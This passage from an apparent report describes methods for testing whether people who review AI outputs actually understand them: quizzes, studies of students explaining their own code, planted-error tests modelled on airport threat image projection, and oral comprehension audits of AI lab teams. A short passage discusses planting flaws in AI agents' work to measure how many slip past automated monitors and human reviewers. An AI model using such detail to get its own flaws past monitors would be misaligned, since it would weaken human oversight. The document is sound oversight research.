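If an AI writes new questions for each file, the insurer can't measure how often people answer every quiz correctly from the output alone. But it could have the AI write questions for 50 old files and measure the percentage of correct answers on those. That percentage would replace the 1 in 4 or 1 in 2 in the guessing calculation. The insurer would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model or the prompt.

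A question that passes the output-only test may still be answerable by copying from the reasoning. To check for this, a third group could see the reasoning with the connections removed, for instance as a list of its numbers and names. If this group answers the question easily, it only tests whether the officer can find a fact on the page. The insurer might still keep the question as a sign of engagement.

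### A randomised test with programmers

A careful quiz can reveal differences that don't appear in finished work. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a code library that helps a program do several things at once. None of them had used it before. Half of them, chosen at random, had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took the same 14-question quiz without AI. It covered concepts, reading code and finding bugs, and included a question about what happens to a parent task when a child task raises an unhandled error.

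The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (p = 0.01). The paper reports this as 17%, but 4.15 out of 27 is 15.4%. A summary by Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives averages of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group, but its chart shows about 65% for the latter, which better matches the 4.15-point gap.

The gap was largest on the debugging questions, which are the closest to what a reviewer does. Yet everyone in the AI group finished both tasks, while 4 of the 26 people in the other group did not finish the second. An employer who looked only at the completed work would have thought the AI group had done better.

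Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of how people used the assistant. Four people who had it write all their code averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others who had it write their code but then asked it questions about that code averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the stronger programmers may have been more curious. Still, Litt's habit of studying an explanation after the agent has finished is close to what the two high scorers did.

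Using AI doesn't always lower later test scores. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) compares this experiment with others, including a supervised trial of 211 people by Contractor and Reyes. In that trial, access to an assistant raised scores on a later test without AI by 0.27 standard deviations. An employer therefore can't tell what a programmer understands from the fact that he used AI, which is a reason to test him.

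Shen and Tamkin put much more work into their quiz than goes into any of the tools' quizzes. They went through five versions and checked that each question was related to the overall score. In one pilot, recordings showed people scrolling between questions and working out answers from code in other questions, so the researchers split the quiz over several pages. An AI that writes three questions about a change in a few seconds could easily write ones that reveal each other's answers.

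But the quiz tested knowledge of a software library, while a reviewer has to judge a particular code change. The experiment also didn't measure whether people with higher scores caught more errors in AI-written code. Everyone took the quiz right after the tasks, and Anthropic acknowledges that this leaves it unclear whether the scores predict lasting skill.

### Asking students about their own programs

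Research on programming students more closely resembles the quiz tools because students answer questions about code they have just submitted. *Let's Ask Students About Their Programs, Automatically* (2021) proposed this method both to make students reflect and to assess their understanding as well as their programs. According to *Let's Ask AI About Their Programs* (2024), such questions can range from syntax to design decisions.

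Lehtinen, Seppälä and Korhonen (2023), in *Automated Questions About Learners' Own Code Help to Detect Fragile Knowledge*, quizzed 291 engineering students in their second programming course on their own code. Each student wrote a program to calculate average rainfall, and almost all the programs passed the automated tests. Software then generated two or three multiple-choice questions about each student's code. The questions were deliberately easy, but 27% of the students got at least one wrong.

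| Question about the student's own code | Correct | Median course points if correct | Median course points if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these are variable names? | 86% | 5,272 | 5,603.5 |
| From which line can the program jump to this one? | 85% | 5,366 | 4,227.5 |
| What is the purpose of this line? | 97% | 5,348 | 3,941 |

The variable-name question tests only recall, and students' answers to it had no detectable relation to how they did on the course. Answers to the other two questions were related to course performance, and both differences were statistically significant, although only 10 students got the purpose question wrong. For an organisation writing a quiz, these results support asking what a step does and what leads to it. The first two questions were about equally hard, so difficulty alone is not a good guide to a question's usefulness.

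An earlier study, *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code* (Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen, 2021), asked adults on an online introductory course to explain in writing small programs that they had written. About a third failed at least one of the three questions on the first exercise. While 95% of the adults could name the two inputs of their function, only 67% could explain where the values came from when they tested it.

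Among the students whose first program worked, those who also explained it correctly earned a median of 98% of the exercise points in the next four chapters, compared with 50% for the others. The questions therefore distinguished between students who had all passed the automated tests. On the second exercise, which had more open-ended questions, the difference was smaller and not statistically significant.

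Course points are an imperfect measure of comprehension, because they also reward persistence and many students drop out. People with more programming experience gave better answers in the 2021 study, so the questions may have measured general ability as much as understanding of a particular program. The researchers weren't sure whether they were measuring comprehension, knowledge of terminology or careful answering. Unlike a beginner, a claims officer or senior programmer may find the questions so easy that her score is weak evidence of understanding.

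Asking people whether they have understood something is no substitute for testing them on it. Lehtinen and colleagues cite a study by Santos and colleagues in which students felt reasonably confident even though they correctly answered fewer than half of the questions about how their programs ran.

### Multiple choice or a written explanation?

Software can mark multiple-choice answers instantly, and every reviewer who picks the same option gets the same mark. But the options supply some of the reasoning a reviewer should do herself, as may have happened in Ghosh's experiment. A written explanation has to come from the reviewer, which makes guessing much harder. Someone who has read only the word "deny" is unlikely to write "The denial depends on a complete count of physiotherapy weeks". However, it is hard to decide what counts as a good explanation.

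People disagree about how to classify answers even when they have agreed on the criteria. In the 2021 study, one researcher classified the students' answers and another classified a sample of the same answers. They agreed 86% of the time, even though the answers were short and the programs simple.

Lehtinen and colleagues also struggled to separate poor understanding from poor English. The course was in English, but many students were not native speakers. One student wrote that when the page opens, "Event listeners are activated." (An event listener is code that waits for something to happen, such as a click.) The student may have meant that the program sets the listeners up, which is right, or that it runs them, which is wrong. Lehtinen and colleagues argue that programmers need to be able to describe their code anyway. That may be true of programmers, but it would be unfair to stop a claims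 officer from approving a file because of her grammar.

An AI grader could make this unfairness worse if it rewards fluent writing, and Mohammad gives no figures on how reliably PR Guard's model grades. Imagine two answers to the question of what could overturn the denial:

- "Only count one clinic. If other clinic have 2 week more, must pay."
- "The determination reflects a thorough assessment of the documented conservative treatment against all applicable policy criteria."

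The first officer knows what the decision depends on and how many weeks would change it, while the second could have guessed everything she wrote from the output. An AI grader that prefers the second answer is useless for this purpose. To test the grader, an insurer can collect real answers, have two experienced officers mark them without seeing the names, and compare their marks with the AI's. It can then rewrite good answers in clumsy English and bad ones in polished English, and check whether the AI's marks change. It should also submit the same answer to the AI several times, since the marks may vary.

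Overall agreement with the officers would be a misleading measure. If 90 out of 100 answers deserve to pass, a grader that passes everyone agrees with the officers 90% of the time but detects none of the bad answers. The insurer needs to count wrong passes and wrong failures separately, and compare wrong failures between native and non-native speakers.

A marking guide that lists the facts a good answer must contain should help more than an instruction to judge whether the reviewer "understands". For the denial, the guide might require the count in step 3, the six-week rule and a source of missing sessions. The insurer could also let officers answer in the language they write best.

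Some formats fall between quizzes and written explanations. *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* (Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen, 2025) notes that researchers also test understanding of code by asking people to suggest a better name for a function. The answer is very short, but it requires knowing what the function does. Similarly, a claims officer could give the number of the step she doubts most and the document that would resolve her doubt. An answer like "3, other clinics' records" is easy to mark, hard to guess and requires almost no English.

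## Can planted errors show whether a reviewer followed the reasoning?

Planted errors test a claims officer during ordinary work, whereas a quiz shows what she understands when she knows she is being tested and makes an effort. The insurer puts known mistakes into a few of the files she reviews and counts how many she reports. If she can explain what is wrong with a step in the reasoning, she must have read that step and thought about it. But her score also depends on how hard the mistakes are to find, how often they appear and how readily she raises an alarm.

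### A wrong denial and a wrong reason

A test with one planted error could run like this:

1. A senior officer picks a file and establishes the right decision and sound reasons for it.
2. She makes one change and records what it is.
3. The software puts the altered file in the reviewer's queue, where it looks like any other.
4. The reviewer approves the file or reports a fault, naming the step and the problem.
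5. The software tells her about the plant and removes it.

The test measures different things depending on which error is planted. Suppose the insurer should pay for a spinal injection because the patient has completed eight weeks of physiotherapy. The senior officer changes the count in step 3 to four weeks and the recommendation to a denial. The reviewer can catch the wrong recommendation by reading the patient's file and deciding the case herself, without opening the system's reasoning. Catching it protects the patient but doesn't show that she followed the system's steps.

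Suppose another patient has had only two weeks of physiotherapy. The policy makes exceptions for growing weakness in the leg and for earlier surgery on the spine, and he has had neither, so the denial is correct. The senior officer plants an error by changing step 4 to "The patient has no weakness in the leg, so none of the policy's exceptions applies." The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the patient could still have had surgery. A reviewer who decides the case from the file will agree with the denial and miss the error. To report it, she has to read step 4 and notice that it leaves out surgery.

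A flawed step behind a correct output is therefore the better test of whether she read the reasoning. The insurer must tell its reviewers to report such steps, because a reviewer might otherwise notice the flaw and still reasonably approve the denial, since it is correct. The report is also useful outside the test, because the same flaw would produce a wrong denial for a patient who has had surgery.

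### Fictional guns in real suitcases

Airports have used planted errors for decades. X-ray machines with *threat image projection* insert stored images of guns, knives and bombs into the pictures of passengers' bags. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes an American system that would log each screener's responses for collection every three months.

In threat image projection, an X-ray machine adds a fictional weapon to the images of 1% to 4% of bags (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025, *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*). A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the machine immediately shows whether it added a weapon. If it did, she examines the image again without the fictional weapon; otherwise, staff inspect the bag further. The European Union requires extra training for screeners who detect too few of the fictional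 weapons.

Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million plants shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They compared the results with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79% of the real items and a higher share of the plants, so a screener who finds 90% of plants will probably find fewer than 90% of real weapons. But the odds of finding the real item rose by nearly half for each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on the plants. Scores on plants therefore help predict real detection, though an earlier study they cite found this link in only one of two data sets.

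In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) had 51 screeners rate 600 X-ray images with projected threats. The screeners judged that 34% contained a visible flaw, such as a weapon that passed through the heel of a shoe, or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. They found these problems in 65% of the images of loose items in trays but only 8% of the images of bags. Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that screeners might learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons.

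Telling people what was planted also carries a risk. Buser and colleagues note that screeners who only ever encounter planted threats may assume a bag is safe once the machine reports that it planted nothing. A claims officer who reports a missing clinic could make the same mistake when the software displays "not a planted error", although the message means that she has found a real error and should pursue it.

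### Why rare errors are easier to miss

Planted errors can also change how carefully people look, because people miss more targets when targets are rare. Wolfe and colleagues demonstrated this *prevalence effect* in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. When the share of bags with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets missed rose fourfold, according to Chen and Howe (2016) in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too. When targets are rare, people become less willing to report one and quicker to decide that there isn't one. They also look at fewer objects in each image, according to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*.

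In the experiments that Chen and Howe review, making people confirm their answers or search for longer didn't help in difficult searches. Adding a second searcher helped little, because the two tended to miss the same targets.

Adding frequent targets did help people find rare ones, but only if the two were similar. People found a rare tool more often when other tools appeared frequently. Putting a water bottle in 44% of the images did not make them more likely to find a gun that appeared in 1%. Planting spelling mistakes would therefore probably not help an insurer's officers find missing clinics.

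Wolfe's team also tried short bursts of frequent targets. Among 1,000 images, 2% of which contained targets, they inserted ten 40-image blocks in which half the images contained targets. During these blocks, they told people whether their answers were right. People then missed rare targets no more often than frequent ones, but raised more false alarms. Two later studies, of cervical-cancer screening and of airport screeners, found that bursts also made people better at telling targets from harmless images. The effect wears off within a few dozen images.

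Chen and Howe tested a constant supply of planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. They told participants about the planted targets. In the first experiment, people searched for 22.8 seconds before reporting that an image had no target, compared with 13.5 seconds without planted targets. But across two experiments, they found no convincing evidence that one searcher with planted targets could tell targets from non-targets better than the existing system of two searchers. They advised against a clinical trial.

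These results make it hard to choose a planting rate. Suppose the AI system is wrong in 6 of an officer's 300 daily files. If the insurer adds 6 planted files, errors are still rare, at about 4% of her files. Reaching 10% would take 27 planted files, which would add 43 minutes of work at 96 seconds each. Reaching 50% would take 288 and nearly double her workload. A low rate is enough to measure her performance but may not make her much more attentive. A high rate might keep her alert, but her score would then show how well she reviews when she expects errors, and she might miss more of them after the planting stopped.

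All of these findings come from searches for objects in images. Following an argument is a different task, so the fourfold figure may not apply to it, although the research on automation bias gives reason to expect a similar effect.

### What does a score of 18 out of 20 prove?

Few plants give an imprecise score. If a reviewer finds a share *p* of *n* planted errors, one standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the range that plausibly contains her true rate:

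(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. A reviewer who finds 18 of 20 planted errors has *p* = 0.9, which gives (0.996 ± 0.163)/1.192, or 70% to 97%. She may miss anywhere from 3% to 30% of such errors.

The table shows how the interval narrows with more planted errors, and how long the insurer would need to collect them if 2% of the outputs contained one. The last column is for an auditor who reviews five AI-drafted reports a day.

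| Plants found | 95% interval | Working days at 300 files a day | Working days at 5 reports a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 60–98% | 2 | 100 |
| 18 of 20 | 70–97% | 4 | 200 |
| 90 of 100 | 83–94% | 17 | 1,000 |
| 180 of 200 | 85–93% | 34 | 2,000 |

The method therefore suits people who review many short items. An employer could pool the results of the auditor's whole team, but would learn little about her in particular.

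Comparing two reviewers is harder still. If two officers each find 80% of such errors in the long run, their scores on 20 planted errors will still differ by four or more about one time in six. One officer could therefore find 18 and the other 14 by chance alone.

Buser and colleagues measured how well plant scores tell screeners apart. They use *reliability*, the share of the differences between scores that reflects real differences between people. When they split each screener's plants in two and compared the halves, reliability rose with the number of plants as an old formula predicts:

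new reliability = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Here *r* is the present reliability and *k* is how many times longer the test becomes. In the first half-year, 93 plants per screener gave a reliability of 0.7. With 159 plants, 1.71 times as many, reliability reached 0.8.

| Reliability | Recommended use | Plants per screener, first half-year | Plants per screener, last half-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | First indication, or comparing groups | 93 | 189 |
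| 0.8 | Minimum for consequences such as extra training | 159 | 324 |
| 0.9 | Ideal for such consequences | 357 | 728 |

The numbers rose because most screeners were finding nearly all the plants by the end, which left little difference between them to measure. No screener saw 728 plants in that last half-year. Claims officers may differ more or less than screeners do, so an insurer would have to calculate its own figures. But it would be hard to justify retraining an officer for missing 4 of 20 plants.

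These calculations account only for chance. An officer can have a narrow interval around a 90% detection rate for planted errors and still miss most real errors if the real ones are harder to find.

### The officer who flags everything

An officer who reports a fault in every file will find every planted error, so her employer also needs her false-alarm rate, the share of sound files in which she reports a fault. *Signal detection theory* combines this rate with the share of planted errors she finds to measure sensitivity and bias separately. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well she tells faulty files from sound ones. Bias, written c, is how ready she is to report a fault.

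d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(90%) is 1.28 and z(5%) is −1.64. A positive c means the officer is reluctant to raise an alarm, and a negative c means she raises one readily. These four invented officers each review 294 files that are sound and some that contain planted errors.

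| Officer | Plants found | Sound files flagged | d′ | c | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 5% | 2.93 | 0.18 | 15 |
| Reluctant | 70% | 0.8% | 2.93 | 0.94 | 2 |
| Suspicious | 90% | 60% | 1.03 | −0.77 | 176 |
| Flags nine files in ten at random | 90% | 90% | 0 | −1.28 | 265 |

Three of the officers have the same score on the planted errors, but one of them is guessing. The reluctant officer has the lowest score, yet she distinguishes good files from bad as well as the careful officer does. She may only need assurance that her manager won't blame her for a false alarm, whereas the suspicious officer needs to learn what a fault looks like. In Park's experiment, people's sensitivity by the same formula was about 1.5 for contradictions and about 0.75 for missing steps.

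The false-alarm rate is hard to obtain from live work. When an officer flags a file without a planted error, she may have found a real one, so somebody has to check. At Buser's airport, the system counted only rejected bags, many of which broke other rules, such as the 100 ml limit on liquids. An insurer could mix in prepared files that experts have found to be sound. Some airport systems can do the equivalent by showing complete stored images of bags, with and without weapons.

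Requiring reviewers to name the faulty step also helps. A reviewer who flags 90% of files and picks one of five steps at random will correctly locate only about 18% of the planted errors. To separate real detection from general suspicion, Lim and colleagues also made participants choose the type of error from five options, three of which were never correct.

### Easy plants, familiar plants and resentful reviewers

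The covert tests suggest that planted errors can be easier to catch than real ones. An insurer can make them more realistic by reusing errors that appeals or second reviews have uncovered, though this leaves out the kinds of error that nobody has noticed yet. It should also delete information, not just insert mistakes. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had AI systems review the papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. Litvak tested only machines and did not measure false alarms, but Park's participants were also weak at spotting omissions.

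Some planted errors are unfair because whether they are errors is a matter of opinion. *Tampered ML* (2026), which tests whether AI models can find flaws in machine-learning experiments, uses a check that an insurer could copy. A human validator sees the original and altered designs side by side and picks the sounder one, then learns what the flaw was and rates it valid, ambiguous or invalid. If experienced officers can't agree that a planted step is wrong, the insurer shouldn't penalize anyone for missing it.

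A reviewer may also recognise a planted error by its style, for example because a person rewrote one step of an AI-written argument. The insurer could have the AI system rewrite the whole argument around the error. It could then show colleagues the altered and original versions, without the patient's file or the policy, and ask which one somebody had edited. If they pick the altered one much more than half the time, the error is recognisable from the wording.

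Even realistic planted errors become familiar. If the insurer always changes the number of weeks, officers will check the number of weeks and skim the rest. The airport in Buser's study replaced at least 10% of its images every year, yet screeners found more and more of them. The screeners may have become better at the job or remembered the images, and the data can't separate the two explanations. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing the easiest images when the average score approaches 90%.

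The objection about trust is harder to answer with data, since neither Buser's study nor Chen and Howe's measured it. An officer who discovers that her manager has been putting false files in her queue may reasonably feel tricked. The insurer can announce that it uses plants without revealing which files contain them. The screeners in Buser's study knew about the plants, and Chen and Howe told their participants because they thought it impossible to deceive professional radiologists in a clinic. People who know about the plants may read more carefully, though an employer may be glad of that. The insurer should also promise not to punish anyone for a score that could easily be due to bad luck.

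### Removing the plants safely

In airport screening, a planted error is only an image on a screen, so a screener who misses a fictional gun hasn't let a real one through. In most other kinds of review, the planted error is in the actual work being reviewed. If an officer approves a planted denial of coverage and the insurer sends it, a patient may go without treatment. A planted security hole in a computer program could do more harm.

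The insurer therefore can't rely on the reviewer to stop a planted file. Its software should hold every planted file after the review, whatever she decides, and a second system should check the list of planted files against the letters about to go out. At the end of each day, the number of planted files removed must equal the number inserted. If one is missing, no letters should go out until somebody finds it.

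Copies of closed cases are safer than live files because no patient is waiting for the decision, but someone has to change the names and dates so the copies don't look old. Programmers can review a planted change in a copy of the project that nobody can release. If the insurer uses a live file, the officer must review the original afterwards, as the screener does with the bag.

The software should tell the reviewer that an error was planted as soon as she reports it. Otherwise she may call a clinic about invented sessions. The insurer should also exclude planted files from its override rates and from the AI system's training data.

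### Tests of professionals who review AI outputs

Nobody appears to have published a trial in 2025 or 2026 that planted errors in the live work of professionals who review AI outputs, though a company may have run one privately. The nearest examples are simulations.

In a 2025 study, 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, and four of the drafts contained errors. *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (epocrates, 2025) reports that the doctors submitted 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts without any edit, and that 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal with the errors adequately, so some doctors edited a faulty draft but left the error in it. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe.

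The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who gave 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. After ten correct ratings to build trust, 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. Because the planted errors were wrong outputs, the experiment measured how far the radiologists deferred to the system and couldn't show whether they would follow its reasoning.

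Regulators and researchers have suggested planting errors in real reviews. The ICO's *Human review* lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an option for organisations to consider. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) call for the leading AI companies to plant flaws in the work of their own AI agents and report how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. They also suggest submitting deliberately flawed proposals for major decisions, such as whether to release a model, and counting how many the decision-makers reject. Apollo has tested two companies' automated monitors with planted failures, but Pistillo and colleagues write that nobody has run, or publicly shared, a comparable test of the human reviewers.

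A combined miss rate would measure how well the whole system works, not whether the human reviewers understand what they review. If a monitor fails to flag a planted error, the reviewer may never see it. The companies would have to report separately how many planted errors reached a reviewer and how many of those the reviewer found. Collecting the results would also be slow. Pistillo and colleagues report that staff at Anthropic manually review about 50 records of AI activity a week. With one planted error in every 50 records, it would take 20 weeks to collect 20 results for the whole team.

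## What can an oral examination by an independent auditor establish?

A research team at a leading AI lab may finish only one experiment a month, which is too few to give a useful score for how well the team catches planted errors. For such teams, Bodkin and colleagues propose a *comprehension audit*, in which independent auditors question the people responsible for a piece of AI-assisted research in person, and those people have to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, the company would have to hold back every release that depends on the work. Nobody had tried the method when the proposal came out in October 2026, and no lab appears to have announced a pilot or published a response since.

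### Who has to explain what

The auditors examine a *contribution*, a meaningful unit of research work that changes the company's products or its beliefs. It could be a finished experiment with its conclusions, a new dataset or a change to the recipe for training a model. Its purpose and effect define it, so one contribution may contain hundreds of code changes or agent runs. A team therefore can't avoid an audit by splitting its work into small pieces, as a programmer can to avoid a quiz from PR Quiz. Whoever directed the work and accepted its results is accountable for all of it, including whatever AI did.

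The auditors test the team as a group. At least one responsible person must be able to answer questions about each important aspect of the project, because Bodkin and colleagues think it unreasonable to expect one researcher to know everything about joint work. A pass is therefore weak evidence of any individual's understanding. For example, the manager who approved the work may not have spoken during the meeting.

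How much the team must know depends on the subject.

| Tier | What it covers | What the team must show |
|---|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, behaviour of the code, research process | Thorough knowledge, including the reasons for key choices |
| Familiarity | Key findings and analysis of results | Good familiarity and appropriate diligence |
| Limited | The model's internal workings and the root causes of its behaviour | No more than the field in general understands |

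Because of the limited tier, a team that adds a dataset doesn't need to know why the model then got better at algebra, but it must know how it filtered the data and what it compared. It is less clear why the team needs only familiarity with the analysis of results, since a wrong conclusion from an experiment can do as much damage as a bug.

### Six stages and one short meeting

The procedure has six stages:

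1. *Onboarding.* Auditors who are already experts in the subject learn the company's systems and methods, much as a new technical employee would.
2. *Monitoring.* They follow code changes, experiments, the allocation of computing power and upcoming releases, and watch for signs of falling attention.
3. *Selection.* Within a fixed budget, they choose contributions at random or for their importance, novelty or warning signs.
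4. *Examination.* They study the contribution, question the team and write a graded report.
5. *Response.* The team can appeal, and the company must fix what the auditors found.
6. *Strategic updates.* The auditors report trends and revise the grading rules with the researchers.

The auditors read the code, results and decision records before they notify the team. They may drop the audit if the risk is low or the records already show good understanding. If they do, they must explain why in a *screening report*, and they can't drop the audit of a contribution they selected at random. Once they notify the team, the meeting must take place before anyone has time to learn what they didn't know, though Bodkin and colleagues don't give a number of days. If the team stalls, the auditors record "Unable to Assess" and the contribution stays on hold until the meeting takes place.

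The company proposes who attends, but the auditors can insist on anyone who played a material part in the work and disregard anyone who didn't.

The meeting has a time limit, for example 90 minutes. The auditors ask what the contribution does, why the team designed it that way, what it depends on and how it fails, and they repeat the answers back to check their understanding. The researchers may use an AI assistant to find and display a file, but not to analyse it or compose an answer. They must disclose anything they learned only after they finished the work. The auditors may prepare with AI if they understand enough to run the meeting and justify the grade themselves.

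### Grades, appeals and the release pause

A team passes if somebody could adequately answer every question about design, code and process, and somebody showed that they had duly considered the findings and results. Small gaps lead only to recommendations. A *conditional pass* sets a deadline for fixing a weakness in a less critical area, or a gap left by a departing colleague. For important systems, Bodkin and colleagues suggest giving the remaining team two months to relearn that colleague's work. A team *fails* if it has a single critical gap or shows a pattern of weak answers about a central part.

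They illustrate the boundary with two fictional cases, which Anthropic's model Claude Fable drafted and they edited. In the first, the team whose program gave unfinished test runs the median score fails. Its leader described the design well, but nobody in the room knows whether an unfinished run has ever won the ranking. In the second, an engineer has rerun a benchmark after a suspicious six-point swing. He names three possible causes, admits that he doesn't know which is right, and can't justify discarding the first result. He passes, with a recommendation to be more rigorous, because he understands what he did and sees the weakness when the auditor points it out.

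Auditors have a sensible reason to pass a researcher who understands the work but showed poor scientific judgement. If they failed people for poor judgement, researchers would hide their mistakes, and the grade would no longer measure understanding. But this means a team can pass with an unreliable result, so the lab still needs somebody to check the science.

After a failure, the company must pause the release and internal use of any system that depends on the contribution until the auditors verify that the team has closed the gap. An executive is responsible for meeting the deadline. After repeated failures, or failures in critical systems, the whole unit loses its authority to release anything, and the company must withdraw affected releases. The paper's introduction also requires the team to stop developing the contribution, but the detailed procedure covers only release and use. A lab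 would have to resolve this discrepancy, because a team could otherwise keep building on work it can't explain.

The team sees a draft of the report and can ask for corrections. The team can then appeal to an audit review board, which may be a regulator, an accrediting body or an internal oversight team. The board should rely mainly on the record of the original meeting, because the team would have more time to study before a new one. The pause continues during the appeal.

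### How many audits does it take to find a failure?

Suppose that a share *p* of a lab's contributions would fail an audit. A randomly chosen contribution passes with probability 1 − p, and *n* of them all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

To reach a chance *D* of finding one, the auditors need:

n ≥ ln(1 − D) / ln(1 − p)

For a failure rate of 25% and a 99% chance of detection, this gives 16.01, so they need 17 audits. Bodkin and colleagues list these numbers:

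| Share of contributions that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of finding one | For a 90% chance | For a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

The formula assumes that the audits are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds for the next. Random draws from the whole lab nearly meet this assumption. But auditors might prefer to take several contributions from one team to save preparation, and a team that doesn't understand one of its projects probably doesn't understand the others. Suppose a lab has four equally productive teams, one of which would fail every audit while the other three would pass. Seventeen audits drawn at random from the whole lab would find a failure 99% of the time. If the auditors picked two teams at random and drew all 17 audits from them, they would find a failure only half the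 time.

The table's figures also hold only if the auditors recognise every failure they meet. If they missed half, 17 audits at a 25% failure rate would give a 90% chance of detecting at least one failure, and they would need 35 audits to reach 99%.

Seventeen audits give only a rough estimate of the failure rate. Even if only 5% of contributions would fail, there is a 58% chance that 17 audits would find at least one failure. By the Wilson formula, one failure in 17 is consistent with a true rate from 1% to 27%. A lab with a 16% failure rate would pass all 17 audits about one time in 20, so 17 passes wouldn't prove that all is well. Bodkin and colleagues use a failure only as a reason to look more closely, which is all that so few audits can support. They also want separate results for audits chosen for coverage and those chosen because of warning signs, which would presumably fail more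 often.

They estimate that 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, so each audit would take roughly 45 auditor hours and 7 staff hours. At that rate, the 90 audits in the first row would occupy two full-time auditors for a year. A frontier lab could easily afford to pay two auditors, but it might struggle to find them.

### Why follow-up questions are hard to rehearse

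A claims officer can memorise the answer to "What does this denial depend on?", but an examiner can test her understanding with follow-up questions. If she answers "a complete count of physiotherapy sessions", he can ask how she knows the count is complete. If she says she checked the clinic's records, he can ask whether the patient attended any other clinic. She can work out these answers if she understands the case, but not from the memorised answer alone.

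Follow-up questions quickly increase the amount a candidate would have to memorise. With 10 opening questions, three possible follow-ups to each and three more to each of those, the candidate would have to prepare 130 answers instead of 10, without knowing which follow-ups the examiner will choose.

Ipeirotis and Rizakos (2026), in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI*, report that a scripted answer fails within one or two follow-up questions. In their New York University course on managing AI products, students handed in thoughtful written analyses, but many could not explain a single decision in them when questioned in class. This is good evidence that written work can hide a lack of understanding. The claim about scripted answers has weaker support because they didn't test it on students who had rehearsed.

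They also don't mind if a student rehearses until she can answer any follow-up, because by then she has learned the material. Rehearsal is a problem for auditors, who want to know whether the team understood its work when it approved it. The examination shows only what people know that day. An engineer who studied the code last night may give better answers than one who understood it perfectly three months ago and has since forgotten the details. Bodkin and colleagues rely on short notice and on records from the time of the work. The records help, but an AI agent can write a design document as easily as code, and the team may not have read either.

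### Would another examiner give the same grade?

Medical schools have long used oral examinations, and researchers have repeatedly found that the result depends partly on the examiner. *Structured approaches to improving outcomes of oral exam* (Torab-Miandoab, Ghafourifard and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 102 studies from health education. Differences between examiners were the most common problem, at 66.7%. In structured examinations, which typically use set questions or a marking guide, agreement between examiners ranged from 0.47 to 0.82, where 1 is perfect. The review *Structured viva validity, reliability, and acceptability as an assessment tool* also found structured examinations more reliable than traditional ones. In *Enhancing medical assessment strategies*, which covers 151 students, paired examiners still gave significantly different average marks even in the structured format.

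Structure also conflicts with free questioning. Candidates can't rehearse for follow-up questions because the questions depend on their answers, but this also means that no two candidates take quite the same examination. *AAPM WGTEACH Report 366*, a report on teaching medical physics, makes this point and adds that examiners find it easier to pick out excellent candidates than to tell poor ones from average ones. Auditors checking comprehension have to make the harder distinction, because the consequences depend on whether a reviewer's understanding is barely adequate or inadequate.

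The proposed audits are partly structured, with a prepared agenda and a common marking guide. In a pilot, Bodkin and colleagues want two auditors to grade separately and agree on at least 90% of their ratings. Because both auditors would hear the same answers in the same meeting, their agreement would show that the marking guide is clear, but not that another pair who asked different follow-up questions would reach the same grade.

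Anxiety and limited fluency can also lower a grade. Torab-Miandoab and colleagues also report anxiety as a common problem in their review, and *Mathematics Anxiety and Statistics Anxiety* cites a comparison by Diaz and colleagues in which anxiety had stronger effects in oral examinations than in written ones. Bodkin and colleagues tell auditors to allow for anxiety, disability and limited fluency and to give people time, but also to consider how much effort an answer took. A long pause may mean that an engineer never understood the code or that she is translating her answer into English, and the auditor has to decide which.

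### An AI examiner for a few dollars

Ipeirotis and Rizakos had AI conduct their final examinations. A voice agent questioned 36 students in autumn 2025 and 37 in spring 2026 about their own projects and a case from the course. The examinations lasted 22 minutes on average in autumn and 30 in spring. Three AI models graded each transcript independently, then read one another's assessments and revised their scores. Another AI step combined these into a final grade. In Socratic Mind, an earlier pilot with 600 students, an AI system asked the questions but people did the grading.

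The examinations were cheap. A $99 monthly voice subscription covered the conversations, and grading cost about $0.29 per student in the first group and $0.96 in the second. A 30-minute examination beyond the subscription's allowance would cost about $3.40. Ipeirotis and Rizakos estimate that two human graders at $25 an hour would have cost $750 for the first group, or about $21 per student.

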